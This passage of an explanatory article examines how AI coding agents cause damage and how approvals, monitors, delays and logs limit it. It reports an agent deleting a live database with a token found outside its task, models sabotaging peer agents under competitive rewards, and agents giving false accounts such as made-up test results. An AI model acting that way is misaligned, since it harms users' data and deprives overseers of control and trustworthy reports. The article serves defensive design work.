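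Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging should have protected the live data. But Abdelwahab does not describe a project token that can change domains but not delete volumes, so a token for managing the live system's domains might still have allowed the deletion.

Crane says Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site for disasters. The recovery suggests that a copy survived, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

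A sandbox that hid the file with the token would have kept the agent from finding it there, but that protection would not work for a task that needed the token. If the developer had asked the agent to change a domain on Railway, for example, the agent would have held the account-wide token legitimately, and the egress allowlist would have had to include Railway's API. Only a token without permission to delete, or a check on the request, could then have stopped the same mistake.

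Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two kinds of mistake that fit this case. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve of, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent used a token meant for something else, and later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

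That explanation is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible account of its behaviour even if it is false. The written rules are more informative. According to Crane, both Cursor and PocketOS had instructed the agent not to take destructive actions unless asked, but it did so anyway.

### When do agents interfere with other agents' work?

Kanchi tested eight models for a related mistake, in which an agent interferes with work assigned to another agent. The tests used two simulated workplaces. One was the queue of security incidents described earlier. In the other, two agents each prepare a software release on shared machines, and both have permission to cancel jobs in either release. If one agent cancels the other's job, the second agent's score falls from 100 to 0.

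Some agents received a reward based only on their own score. Others competed, and in the fully competitive version an agent with score S, whose peer had score T, received

R = 50 + (S − T)/2.

Cutting the peer's score from 100 to 0 therefore raised the agent's reward by 50, even if its own score did not change.

For three of the models, Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included interfering with the peer, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain. The tool for interfering was always available. The table shows the number of runs, out of 52, in which the agent used it on the peer's work.

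| Reward | Interfering with the peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score only | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score only | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The permissions were the same throughout, so the large differences came from the reward and how the software presented the choice. Designers can apply this by leaving actions on other people's work out of the options agents are shown and by not rewarding agents for beating each other.

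An agent may still take an action that was left off the list. In a smaller test with security incidents, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs even though the action was unlisted. At PocketOS, the agent wrote the deletion request itself, using a token nobody had given it for the task.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of their 100 combined runs. They usually explained that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and less often that the work belonged to another agent. Such reluctance might not stop an agent that does not realise it is harming anyone. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra did not interfere either, but it returned no text on most calls, so its result is little evidence of restraint.

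Confining agents to their assigned work blocks this interference but, as the exaggerated severity ratings showed, does not prevent all harm.

### What should an approval request show?

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the deletion. If it had shown a developer the command, they would have seen Railway's address, a token and a volume identifier made of letters and digits. A developer working on a staging task could easily have assumed the volume belonged to staging.

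A useful request would have shown that the volume held the live database, that its backups would be deleted too, that the customer could not undo the deletion, and that the token came from a file unrelated to the task. Software should look up these facts instead of relying on the agent, because a mistaken agent would probably repeat its mistake in the request.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes similar recommendations, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It proposes that approval requests show whether and how an action can be undone. In the survey, 69.2% of those asked about permissions were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less willing to approve something that did not fit the task.

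Reading a command carefully does not always reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a project containing a malicious package. The developer sees a request to run an ordinary build command, but the command also reads their SSH key and changes a settings file.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message or email. The message would have to go to a phone or mailbox that the agent can't use. Crane also suggests making the user type the volume's name, but this is weaker because an agent that can call the API could supply the name.

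Users should also be able to tell what a refusal covers. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user who stops an agent from reading a password file could also forbid anything else that requires a password.

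### How often do people approve?

Several measurements exist, but they cover different kinds of approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025.

Anthropic has twice published the share of permission requests that Claude Code users accept, first in its article on building auto mode and then in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The second article also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a simulated workday in which an agent sometimes tried to do more than it should.

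| Source | What people were reviewing | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Agents' pull requests, in each person's earlier reviews | 30.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Agents' pull requests, in each person's later reviews | 36.8% |
| Anthropic, first article | All permission requests in Claude Code | 93% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | All permission requests in Claude Code | 97% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | One dangerous command per tester | 86.4% |
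| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Excessive actions, with a request for each action | 40.3% |

In the experiment with dangerous commands, testers caught about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is better evidence of carelessness than the 97% approval rate, which could be high because most commands are safe.

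The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic, which ran the study, was also promoting an alternative to manual approval. Participants in the simulated working day did much better, rejecting about 60% of the excessive actions, so the result depends heavily on the setting.

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers' written comments on the code fell by 22% as the reviewers gained experience. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. This suggests that people got used to agents' work and checked it less. But the agents may also have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals of their code were deserved.

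Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since frequent users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review.

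Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Even a thorough code review can miss a deleted database, because the deletion may leave no trace in the code.

### "Always allow" and automatic approval

Many tools let the user permanently approve a kind of action. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program. A developer who sets such a rule to avoid interruptions during tests also removes the approval request that might otherwise have appeared before the agent deleted something.

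Writing rules in advance may not be safer than deciding on each action. In the first 94 valid responses to the simulated-day experiment, the share of excessive behaviour that participants blocked was 25 percentage points lower among those who wrote their own rules than among those who decided on each action. The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that their rules still referred to them, but this does not show that writing rules made them careless, because the rules determined which actions they saw.

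Salerno and colleagues warn developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some of their interviewees approved requests out of habit or because they were in a hurry, and a system that learned from those approvals would automate decisions the users had made without much thought.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review riskier actions. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a mistaken agent's justifications can't influence the review. It also doesn't receive tool results, which makes it harder for injected text to reach it.

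In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, while people blocked 143. Only six of the commands that people blocked got past auto mode, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

Auto mode did less well on 52 real overeager actions by Anthropic's own agents, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" a pull request does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

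Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people missed most dangerous commands in an experiment. Someone who receives one such request a week may read it more carefully than the fiftieth request of the afternoon. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

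People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is gradually straying from a long task, but a nine-second deletion leaves little time to intervene.

### Giving people time to undo a mistake

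Before the PocketOS incident, customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume if they deleted it through Railway's website, but not if a program deleted it through the API. Abdelwahab says Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and delays deleting the backups. These delays would probably have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes.

Railway's new rule delays every deletion, whether the request comes from a person, a misled agent or a thief with a stolen token, so it does not depend on recognising a mistake. The rule works only if the token that requests a deletion cannot also shorten or skip the delay.

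Railway also offers staged changes, which collect proposed changes to a project for the user to review together. The changes take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard any of them first. Railway's own agent puts all its destructive operations through this review. Most of the protection would be lost if an agent could deploy the changes itself.

Abdelwahab recommends that other agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and lets users choose the projects an agent can reach. Using it would have kept the long-lived token off PocketOS's disk. But an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

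Zhong and colleagues apply staging to files on the user's own computer. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also saves the state of the files after each command, so the agent can see what the command changed and go back if necessary.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

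YoloFS cannot hold back a request to a remote service, so it would not have delayed the deletion at Railway. But it can prompt the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, so it might have prevented the deletion by keeping the agent from reading the token.

### Deletions, payments and disclosures

How much a delay helps depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | What can reverse it | What may be impossible to recover |
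|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Cancelling during the delay, or restoring a separate backup | Work done since the last backup, and time lost while the system was down |
| Payment | Cancelling before the money leaves, or getting a refund | Money the recipient has already moved |
| Disclosure | Nothing | Whatever anyone has read or copied |

People can often reverse a deletion, but not always. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, 31% was easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. These figures include leaks as well as lost files, and people are probably more likely to report disasters than mistakes they fixed quickly.

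Even a complete recovery can come too late to prevent some harm. PocketOS got its data back only after its customers had spent a weekend without it. After PocketOS restored the old backup, some newer customers were missing from its database while the payment company kept billing them.

A bank can hold a payment for a day so that the user can cancel it. After that, recovering the money may depend on the recipient, the bank and the payment method. A delay is especially useful for a new payee, who could be a thief, because a refund is usually easier to get from an honest shop. A payment ceiling limits the loss if nobody notices the mistake in time.

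A disclosure has to be stopped before it happens, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. An email program can hold a message for a few minutes before sending it, and an agent can prepare a pull request privately for someone to check. If the agent leaks a token, the owner can revoke it to prevent further use, but there is no equivalent remedy for the salary revealed in Invariant's GitHub demonstration.

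People's attention is limited, so a designer should ask for approval mainly where a delay can't help. Deletions can often go ahead without approval after a 48-hour delay. Publishing private data or paying a new recipient is a better reason to interrupt someone.

### What does a log add?

A log of an agent's actions can help people notice a deletion while they can still cancel it, though it does not prevent the action. It can also show which files the agent read and which tokens it used, so the owner knows what to revoke.

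In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, but 57.9% of those asked in Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted persistent information or audit logs.

An agent's own account of what it did is not a substitute for a log. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. The agent application, the tool server or the remote service should therefore write the log and keep it where the agent can't change it.

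A log of requests and tokens may not reveal a mistake. Abdelwahab says Railway's API treated the PocketOS deletion like a request from an ordinary deployment script. Giving each agent its own token would at least show which requests came from an agent.

Comparing the log with a record of assignments can reveal more than the log alone. Kanchi used ordinary code to search the logs and flag any permitted action that changed something assigned to another agent.

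Logs also have to survive failures, because an investigator is likely to need the record of a run that crashed. When 50 of Kanchi's runs crashed, the software deleted their partial logs before retrying, so Kanchi can't determine whether any of those runs contained violations.

Someone also has to check the log in time. Railway's 48-hour window for cancelling a deletion begins when the agent requests it, and in 10% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed only later. Automatically notifying a volume's owner as soon as anyone schedules its deletion would make the owner much more likely to cancel in time.
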